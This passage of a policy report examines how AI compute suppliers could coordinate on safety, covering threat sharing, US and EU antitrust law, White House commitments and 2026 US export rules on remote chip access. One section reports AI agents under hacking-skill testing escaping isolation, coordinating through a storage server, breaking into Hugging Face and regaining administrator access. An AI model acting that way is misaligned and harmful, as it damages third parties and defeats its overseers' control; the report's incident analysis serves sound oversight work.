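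According to the Frontier Model Forum, the agreement's first year led to concrete security improvements at member companies and helped produce practical resources against misuse. The Forum gives no examples and doesn't say how many reports there were, so outsiders can't tell whether members share their serious problems or only the harmless ones. The agreement still shows that competitors, including three large suppliers, can settle the legal and technical terms for sharing some information.

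Nvidia has since become involved in a separate plan, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance announced the exchange in August 2026, about three weeks after an attack that showed how slowly such findings can spread.

### Who knew what during the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got out through Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages, and then worked partly from someone else's application on Modal, a cloud company. About 700 agents took part, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

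The table combines information from OpenAI's August technical report, the July statement by OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and press reports. Axios' report, *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), included a statement from Modal.

| Date | What the company knew | Whom it told |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's security staff saw agents using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
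| 5–6 July | OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator access to Artifactory | JFrog, on 6 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in, but not whose | The public; it had also told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI knew of the break-in, but not of its own role | Hugging Face, which it asked as a customer whether its data was safe |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys in its agents' files | Hugging Face |
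| 21 July | OpenAI knew that its models were responsible | The public |
| 28 July | Modal knew that the agents had used a customer's application | The press |

Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) dates the first contact between the two companies to around 20 July. This probably refers to their first discussion of OpenAI's role, since OpenAI describes an earlier contact, on 17 July, as an ordinary customer inquiry.

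The companies found the connection within a day of comparing their findings. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and had seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the outside storage account that the agents had used. If Hugging Face had circulated these details privately on 16 July, OpenAI might have recognised its own involvement up to four days earlier. That would have been too late to stop the break-in at Hugging Face, which ended on 13 July. But an earlier match might have prevented what happened on 19 July, when other agents found key material left over from the attack and used it to regain administrator access inside OpenAI.

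The most serious failure happened inside OpenAI, so better sharing between companies would not have fixed it. OpenAI staff saw the message board in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals. Prompt reporting also had limits. OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw a day after finding the damage, but two days later the agents were back on the internet through a different flaw.

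Modal, the compute supplier in this case, probably had little to report. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* explains that a customer had built its application to run code submitted by anyone on the internet, and that the agents never broke out of that customer's container. To Modal, this may have looked like normal use. The note does not give the date Modal found out. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the agents got into four accounts on four services, and that OpenAI was still promising in late July to notify the owners. Customer checks and compute totals would not have helped either, because OpenAI would pass any identity check and is already known to train large models.

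When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model on its own machines. Besides warning each other about suspicious customers, suppliers could vouch for known security teams, which could solve this problem.

The best evidence for sharing is what happened after OpenAI's incident. When Anthropic learned of it, the company reviewed its own security tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident*. It announced them on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic needed no private agreement to do this because the news was public, starting with a victim that chose to come forward.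 Reporting laws might not have made the incident public, since California officials said that the attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, although OpenAI did notify the European authorities.

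## Does competition law allow suppliers to agree on safety?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete for the same customers, so competition law covers any agreement among them, including one about safety. They can probably share technical warnings about attacks, and they can probably write a common standard for checking customers as long as each company decides for itself whom to serve. A joint decision to refuse a particular developer would be much riskier legally in the United States and the European Union.

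### How US courts judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central US competition statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must show that the companies had an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without asking why the companies made them. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for AI companies, lists price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and restricting output as illegal per se. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing benefits for competition against harms. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition, for example by raising prices. The companies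 can then point to a benefit, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved it too. Many plaintiffs fail at the first step, so the court's choice of test often decides the case.

A private plaintiff that wins collects three times its losses. It can collect the whole sum from any one member of the agreement, and that member can't make the others pay their share. If four suppliers jointly refused to supply a developer and a court put the developer's losses at $100 million, one of the four, a neocloud with 1% of the market, could owe the full $300 million. Small suppliers therefore have a lot to fear from a lawsuit, and they already have the least reason to stay in an agreement.

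### Boycotts for a good cause

An agreement among competitors not to deal with someone is called a group boycott. In 1941 the Supreme Court condemned a boycott by the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, an association of clothing manufacturers who believed they were stopping the theft of their designs. Other companies copied the designs and sold the copies more cheaply. Neither copyright nor patents protected the designs, so the Guild's members agreed not to sell to any shop that stocked copies. The members made more than 60% of the more expensive women's garments, and more than 12,000 retailers signed up to the scheme. The Guild inspected shops, audited its members' books, fined members who sold to a banned shop and ran tribunals to decide what counted as a copy.

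The Court held that the boycott would be illegal even if state law prohibited the copying. It also objected that the Guild had set itself up as a kind of private government, with its own rules and punishments. Cloud companies that agreed to refuse certain customers, hired an auditor and penalised members who broke the agreement would be creating a similar system.

Later decisions narrowed the per se rule. In 1985, the Court declined to apply it to Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops that had expelled a member without a hearing, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed to compete. The Court also held that the lack of a hearing made no difference under antitrust law. A year later, in a case about Indiana dentists who had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, the Court explained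 that the per se rule generally applies when firms with market power boycott suppliers or customers to keep them from dealing with a competitor. The dentists argued that insurers who relied on X-rays might refuse to pay for necessary treatment, but they still lost under the rule of reason.

### Is safety a defence?

The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price. It argued that low bids would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers couldn't justify their rule by claiming that competition was dangerous.

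This is the main obstacle to a safety norm under US law. If suppliers tell a court that refusing a customer restricts competition but prevents a disaster, the court may disregard the safety benefit. One antitrust expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposes changing this, because regulators who may trade competition for safety could next be asked to trade it for any other social goal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sees some room for an exception, because a court might consider that most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have bought anything from the companies. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years in court testing this argument.

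Suppliers have a better chance under competition law if they can show that a shared norm improves what they sell. For example, a shared security standard makes rented compute more valuable because customers want their models protected from thieves. An agreement to refuse a customer is hard to defend this way, because that customer gets no product at all.

The Supreme Court has said that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps companies with an interest in blocking competitors from biasing the result. The case, *Allied Tube* (1988), concerned the National Electrical Code, a private safety code that many US governments adopt as law. Its publisher was about to consider allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit, who said that plastic was a fire hazard, recruited 230 new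 members for the publisher's annual meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded a plastic-conduit maker $3.8 million before trebling, and the Court refused to shield the steel companies from liability. A customer-check standard that Google's AI team helped to write would be open to suspicion of the same kind of bias.

### One supplier acting alone

Section 1 does not apply to a supplier that decides alone, because there is no agreement. In *Colgate* (1919) the Supreme Court confirmed that a company may choose whom it deals with, provided it isn't trying to create or keep a monopoly. Amazon could therefore announce that it will not serve any developer that rejects an outside audit, and then refuse those that do. Google could read the announcement and adopt the same policy, since copying a competitor isn't in itself an agreement.

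It can be hard to tell whether companies are copying each other or have made an agreement. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies on behalf of paying customers across the country. They claim that these statements were a large part of an illegal agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), but they do not object to a company slowing down by itself. In November, Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) still described the case as a proposed class action. Cloud companies that announced matching policies within hours of each other would invite a similar lawsuit.

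Felstead identifies a deeper problem with agreements to pause AI development. Firm commitments, notices to the other members, verification and consequences for leaving make a pause more likely to work, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Similarly, suppliers that monitor each other and threaten to retaliate, which helps sustain cooperation in the models of repeated games, also produce evidence that can be used against them.

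A supplier with a very large market share has less freedom even when it acts alone, because Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits monopolisation even without an agreement. The Justice Department was reportedly investigating Nvidia on such grounds, according to Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). In the EU, Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, adopted its first guidelines on the article in 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Competition Currents* (2026). If Nvidia refused to sell to a company that designs rival chips, regulators would want to know whether safety was the real reason. Nvidia could defend the refusal more easily if it had published the safety rule behind it beforehand and applied that rule to everyone.

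A condition in Nvidia's contract with CoreWeave is also an agreement, but it is between a seller and a buyer, and US courts judge such agreements by the rule of reason. Nvidia employees still warned that the company's AI Compute Partnership might attract antitrust scrutiny. The risk is greater if each neocloud accepts the condition only because Nvidia promises that the others will too. A court may then find that the neoclouds have agreed among themselves, with Nvidia as the go-between.

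### The European exemption

In the EU, Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also bans agreements and "concerted practices" (looser coordination) that restrict competition. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes that companies can break this rule by exchanging information, even without a formal agreement. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

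Article 101(3) exempts an agreement if the companies prove that it meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. The agreement may restrict the companies only as far as the benefit requires, and it must not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

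Safety agreements have a better chance under EU law than under US law. In its *CECED* decision, published in 2000, the European Commission exempted an agreement by manufacturers to stop making the least efficient washing machines, partly because lower pollution would benefit society. Under the Commission's narrower 2023 guidelines, benefits to society count only if the people who benefit overlap substantially with the buyers of the product. Suppliers could argue that nearly everyone uses services that run on rented compute, so the people an AI disaster would harm are largely the product's users.

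The table gives a rough judgement of how three possible agreements would do.

| Condition in Article 101(3) | Sharing threat indicators | Common KYC standard | Joint refusal of a developer that rejects audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress or better products | Companies fix flaws sooner | Fewer customers with false identities | More developers may accept audits |
| Fair share for consumers | Yes, safer machines | Probably, if checks stay cheap | Doubtful: the public may gain, but the developer and its users lose |
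| Nothing more restrictive than necessary | Yes, if prices and customer names stay out | Probably, because customers could otherwise go to whoever asks the fewest questions | Doubtful, because each supplier could refuse alone |
| Competition remains | Yes | Yes, on price, speed and hardware | Doubtful if the members hold most of the available chips |

### Sharing threat indicators

Suppose CoreWeave sends Amazon and Google the addresses and malicious files that an intruder used. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, covered this kind of sharing in a joint policy statement in April 2014. They said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because the information is usually technical and very different from competitively sensitive information such as prices and business plans.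 They would judge such sharing by the rule of reason. They also reaffirmed the Justice Department's 2000 decision not to challenge a similar exchange among electricity companies.

Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. The act was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods, so a company that relies on it needs to check whether it is still in force. In the EU, this kind of sharing probably doesn't restrict competition, in which case CoreWeave wouldn't need the exemption.

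Sharing warnings about customers or pooling compute totals may carry more legal risk. The 2015 act expressly does not permit companies to exchange customer lists or organise boycotts. A court may also compare a clearing house that collects each supplier's figures to the pricing software in recent cases. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino hotels that had allegedly given current, non-public data on prices and occupancy to the same software company and mostly followed its recommendations. According to Mayer Brown, this ruling and an earlier one on similar software both depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information.

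The clearing house described earlier would pool such information, but it would be much easier to defend because it would handle no prices and would tell suppliers only that a customer had passed the threshold. Suppliers could strengthen their case by limiting reports to very large customers and sending the notices to safety staff who have no role in sales.

### Adopting a common KYC standard

A common standard sets out which documents cloud companies should collect and which warning signs they should look for. If each company then makes its own decision about the customer, a US court would probably apply the rule of reason. The plaintiff would have to show harm to competition, which is difficult when the check adds about 0.5% to the cost of a large order. One of the Chamber's experts suggests a standard-setting organisation for safety work of this kind. A US statute already limits the damages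 such an organisation may have to pay, but the limit does not cover the companies that take part.

Suppliers could make a lawful standard unlawful by adding unnecessary terms. If they agreed to charge every customer the same fee for the check, a court could treat the fee as price fixing. They could also drive out neoclouds by writing requirements that only large companies can meet, such as a security team at every data centre.

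Under the European Commission's guidelines, a standard normally doesn't restrict competition if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply and everyone has access to the standard on fair terms. A voluntary know-your-customer standard could meet these conditions, but Google could then drop it whenever a large customer complained. If the members had to apply it, they might need the exemption. They could argue that a binding rule is necessary because the first company to question its customers closely would lose some of them to the others.

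### Refusing a developer that rejects outside audit

Suppose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle agree not to rent more than 32,000 H100s to any developer that refuses an independent safety audit, and a start-up refuses. The start-up could argue that the agreement is a boycott like the Fashion Originators' Guild's. The four companies hold a large part of the world's AI compute, the start-up can't train a leading model without chips, and Google is one of its competitors.

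The suppliers would reply that they want the start-up to accept an audit, not to keep it away from any competitor. They could add that it can still rent from CoreWeave. These arguments might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but the suppliers would still have to show that their agreement benefits competition. If their only justification was public safety, a court would probably reject it, as in the engineers' case. The option of renting from CoreWeave is the suppliers' best argument, but it also makes the norm easy to avoid. If CoreWeave joined to close that gap, the agreement would work better but be harder to defend.

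The closest European case is just as discouraging. Three large Slovak banks agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech currency-exchange company that competed with them and needed accounts at Slovak banks to operate. One bank argued that Akcenta had no licence to do business in Slovakia. In *Slovenská sporiteľňa* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that this was irrelevant. The Court also considered the exemption unlikely to apply, because the banks could have complained to the authorities instead of removing Akcenta from the market themselves. Suppliers would have less of an excuse than the banks, since a developer that turns down a private audit may not be breaking any law. Suppliers could argue that no authority has the power to order such an audit, but a court might conclude that legislators should decide whether to require one.

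A legally safer approach is for each supplier to write its own policy and sign its own contract with an auditor. Felstead discusses a similar scheme for AI developers and considers it easier to defend than a direct agreement, though he warns that it can still work like one. Suppliers would have to decide separately, so Amazon could never be sure Google would refuse the same customer.

### The dispute of 2026

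In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors, saying they no longer reflected the law. The guidelines had been US companies' main official guide to these questions. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. The guidelines had offered a "safety zone" to most collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of a market, so they would have offered little protection to the largest cloud companies. On 23 February 2026, the agencies requested public comments on new guidance, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026). Several commenters asked the agencies to protect safety work among AI developers.

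Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay at the centre of the lawsuit, made the question much more prominent in September. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging". He wanted the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman answered that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption than Amodei had proposed, which would let them slow down together.

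Past and present officials were sceptical of an antitrust exemption, according to an analysis on the legal website Mondaq. Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep others out. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under Biden, said that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now leads the division, took a similar view, but he offered to meet any AI developer with a concern and mentioned the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a possible model.

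Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption. Many of them wanted guidance or such letters, and one asked for prompt replies. But neither guidance nor a letter prevents a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing, and private plaintiffs brought the case against the four AI companies.

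The agencies do not appear to have published new collaboration guidelines by early December 2026. The Justice Department released guidance on AI on 3 December, but it covers how prosecutors should assess companies' compliance programmes, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). By then Amodei was proposing legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). If Congress required companies to slow down, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because companies would be obeying a law rather than conspiring. The government can also sponsor voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act.

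### What carries over to suppliers

The dispute is about AI developers that want to slow down their own work. Officials' acceptance of shared security warnings should also apply to suppliers, because the 2014 statement covers companies in any industry. Their suspicion of slowdowns also applies if suppliers agree on how much compute to sell. Holland & Knight note that Amodei's plan could include limits on training compute. If suppliers agreed on such limits and left chips idle, they would be directly restricting output, and rental prices would probably rise.

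An agreement to refuse a few dangerous customers is less like a slowdown, because in a shortage somebody else rents the chips and total output stays the same. But it raises a different legal problem. Unlike the developers in the 2026 dispute, who want to restrain themselves, suppliers would be restraining someone else. The refused customer would know exactly what it lost and have a strong reason to sue. A waiver limited to safety conversations among developers wouldn't protect suppliers, and even one that covered suppliers' conversations might not cover what they do afterwards.

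### Who should decide who may build AI?

Some critics would object to a safety agreement even if it were legal. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive proposed to slow. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, explains that established companies could benefit because a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences whether and when a competitor's model passes it.

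Suppliers that require outside audits could entrench large developers without meaning to. If an audit costs $5 million and each chip rents for $2.35 an hour, the audit adds about 3% to the cost of renting 32,000 H100s for 90 days. If suppliers lowered their threshold to 3,600 H100s to keep up with better training methods, the same audit would add about 27%. A start-up might have to give up over an expense that OpenAI would hardly notice.

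The more serious worry is about the suppliers' power. If every large supplier refused to sell to a start-up, the start-up couldn't vote out their executives, and an exemption would take away its main remedy, an antitrust lawsuit.

Supporters of coordination have proposed safeguards. The analysis on Mondaq advises companies to define a collaboration narrowly, share as little sensitive information as possible, keep making their own decisions and consider whom they might exclude. Felstead suggests that Congress could allow limits on output for specific safety reasons, through a transparent, temporary and reviewable process. An agreement between suppliers could therefore have published criteria, an expiry date, membership open to every neocloud and an independent body to hear appeals. It could also bar Google's AI developers from decisions about their competitors.

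Supporters can also argue that a published rule with a right of appeal would be an improvement, because suppliers such as Amazon can already turn a start-up away without giving a reason. But today that start-up can go to Google, and the agreement is meant to close off that option. An appeals body would make mistakes less likely, though it might not help in court. The Fashion Originators' Guild had one too, and the Supreme Court counted it against the guild.

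## What have suppliers done so far, by choice and under orders?

Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have publicly made safety promises to the US government rather than to each other. The promises concern the companies' own AI models, and nobody penalises a company that breaks them. In November 2026 the government restricted who may use the suppliers' chips. About a week after the restriction took effect, Nvidia had reportedly stopped shipments to four countries.

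### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, to sign eight voluntary commitments on AI. Nvidia and seven others signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy). The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept them.

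In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and scored each of the 16 signatories on all 30. The team counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every case separately and had to quote a source for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

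The average company earned 52.3% of the points. OpenAI did best with 83.3% and Apple worst with 13.3%. The table shows the four large compute suppliers among the signatories.

| Company | All 30 indicators | Information sharing | Security of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 76.7% | 75% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 75% | 67% |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 75% | 33% |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | 25% | 0% |
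| Average of all 16 | 52.3% | 50% | 17% |

The paper's text gives Microsoft 83.3% and Google 80%, but the detailed scores in its table add up to the lower figures shown here. The lower figures are probably right, since they fit the average the paper reports for Frontier Model Forum members.

Information sharing had four indicators. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum, because they all belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute. Nvidia earned none of the other three. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also earned points for sharing information with other companies and for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. The point for the risk forum went mostly to members of the Frontier Model Forum, which Nvidia had not joined. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for giving the government non-public information, by agreeing to let a government institute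 test their models. A company could therefore score 75% largely by joining organisations, whether or not it told them anything important.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. Just one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on securing their weights, though some of them may well have had decent security. Amazon would have the same trouble checking on Google, because suppliers can't tell whether a company is keeping a promise if the promise doesn't require disclosure.

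The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 42.5% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing business practices fitted the commitments better.

None of the 30 indicators concerns selling chips or renting out compute, so Nvidia's 50% is a score for Nvidia as a developer of AI models, which is a small part of its business. The paper criticises the White House for asking nearly the same things of every company, and recommends separate commitments for each layer of the supply chain. The next White House agreement did not include separate commitments.

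### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

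1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the process and receives reports from the internal and outside reviewers.

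The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times points out that it is not legally enforceable. The accord does include a line, quoted by the Indian news agency IANS, that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism.

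All four layers concern a company's own models, and none of the other terms these reports describe covers who may buy chips or rent compute. Nvidia could keep all these promises and still sell to anyone it liked. Nvidia and Google might be able to discuss customer checks at the regular meetings, but most other large suppliers would be absent. Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and AMD's chief executive Lisa Su attended the White House event but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times. The accord would have been relevant to Amazon and Microsoft because they also build AI models, even though it does not cover their cloud businesses.

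By early December, the accord had produced plans but few results that outsiders could check. On 4 October, Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee the technology. Its head, Jay Clayton, said the government must turn the accord into action and that the task force was considering requiring AI developers to report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

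On 3 December officials met the signatories, including Nvidia, and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. Specific deadlines, such as the one for hiring an auditor, make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, but the only reported consequence of missing one is embarrassment.

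### The rule on remote access to chips

Two weeks before that meeting, the US Commerce Department introduced a rule that does concern the supply of compute. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. But Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres outside China, and their demand drove a construction boom in Malaysia and Indonesia.

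The new rule targets this practice. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public is still commenting on it. BIS (2026) describes the rule's purpose as keeping sensitive technology from being used to threaten US national security. Unusually, the bureau's announcement says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the seller knows that the data centre gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of computing power. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A seller also counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that the data centre gives such access.

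The unit is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs up to about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that it takes 758 H100s to exceed a combined TPP of 12 million. It takes 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s.

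This threshold is far lower than those discussed for safety norms. At 40% utilisation, 32,000 H100s can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, while 758 would need more than ten years. A safety norm with a threshold this low would require checks on a huge number of harmless customers. The low threshold is workable here because the rule applies only to customers from certain countries, and a supplier can usually find out where a company has its headquarters more easily than what it plans to train.

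The count includes "linked data centers", which share work and data as a single system, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated cloud providers, but officials might count the data centers as linked if the company joined them for one training run.

The rule also applies to chips that suppliers have already sold. If a foreign data centre bought its chips for local customers, its operator needs a licence to start serving Chinese customers above the threshold, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Nvidia could try to put a similar condition in future contracts, but it could not impose one on chips it sold without one.

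The rule lets a data centre serve Chinese companies without a licence if those companies use the chips only to recommend products or content to users, as online shops and social media do, and the exporter reports the arrangement. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported.

### Checking the customer's customers

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell servers to a cloud company in Malaysia. Nvidia must ask for the results of the company's own customer checks, keep them and be able to give them to BIS. Those checks must cover who owns or controls each customer, directly or indirectly, so that a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary. If the cloud company can't or won't answer, the law presumes that Nvidia knew of a prohibited use unless Nvidia resolves the doubt before it ships.

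Even if a sale needs no licence, the seller must warn the buyer that serving restricted companies later will require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The firm adds that the rule covers computing power used to train or supply models for those companies. A data centre may therefore have to ask who owns a customer and, if the ownership is acceptable, what the customer does with its finished model.

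A few months earlier, some neoclouds had reportedly objected when Nvidia wanted to approve their customers under its AI Compute Partnership. The law now requires Nvidia to look into those customers. A neocloud outside the United States that refuses to answer Nvidia's questions can't easily switch to AMD, because AMD has to ask them too. As long as Nvidia asks only what the rule requires, it also doesn't risk being accused of asking for commercial reasons.

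The rule also requires foundries such as TSMC to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted products for data centres. Foundries have fewer ways to rebut that presumption if the US government has not approved or authorised the chip's designer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that chip designers in Israel may face immediate disruption because they can't qualify as authorised. One set of rules therefore binds chip designers, foundries, server makers and foreign cloud companies, which an agreement among companies at a single layer could not do.

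### Five countries and 90 days

Sellers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the intended use. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the rule describes these countries as having a higher-than-normal risk of chips being diverted to prohibited users. The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. Microsoft can therefore keep adding chips to a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The exemption gives the US hyperscalers an advantage over local neoclouds.

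Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to companies covered by the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they face future export restrictions. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define "significant", though BIS seems to mean the 12 million threshold. The rule also doesn't identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift.

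Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether BIS had the authority to issue all of the rule. The bureau used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now says that a 2023 rule already required a licence in some of these cases, for example if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute, and that companies in violation should report themselves. The law firm calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements significant but contestable, and someone may well challenge them in court.

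### Nvidia stops shipping

A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. According to three people with knowledge of the matter, companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build Nvidia's chips into servers, told buyers that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Nvidia declined to comment, according to CNA, which carried the story as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*.

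The halt could affect a good deal of business. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72% more than the year before. That figure overstates what is at risk in the four countries, because it includes some sales in Taiwan and China. Nvidia also had more orders than chips that month, so it could probably sell most of the servers elsewhere. It was in a much worse position in 2025, when Washington restricted the H20.

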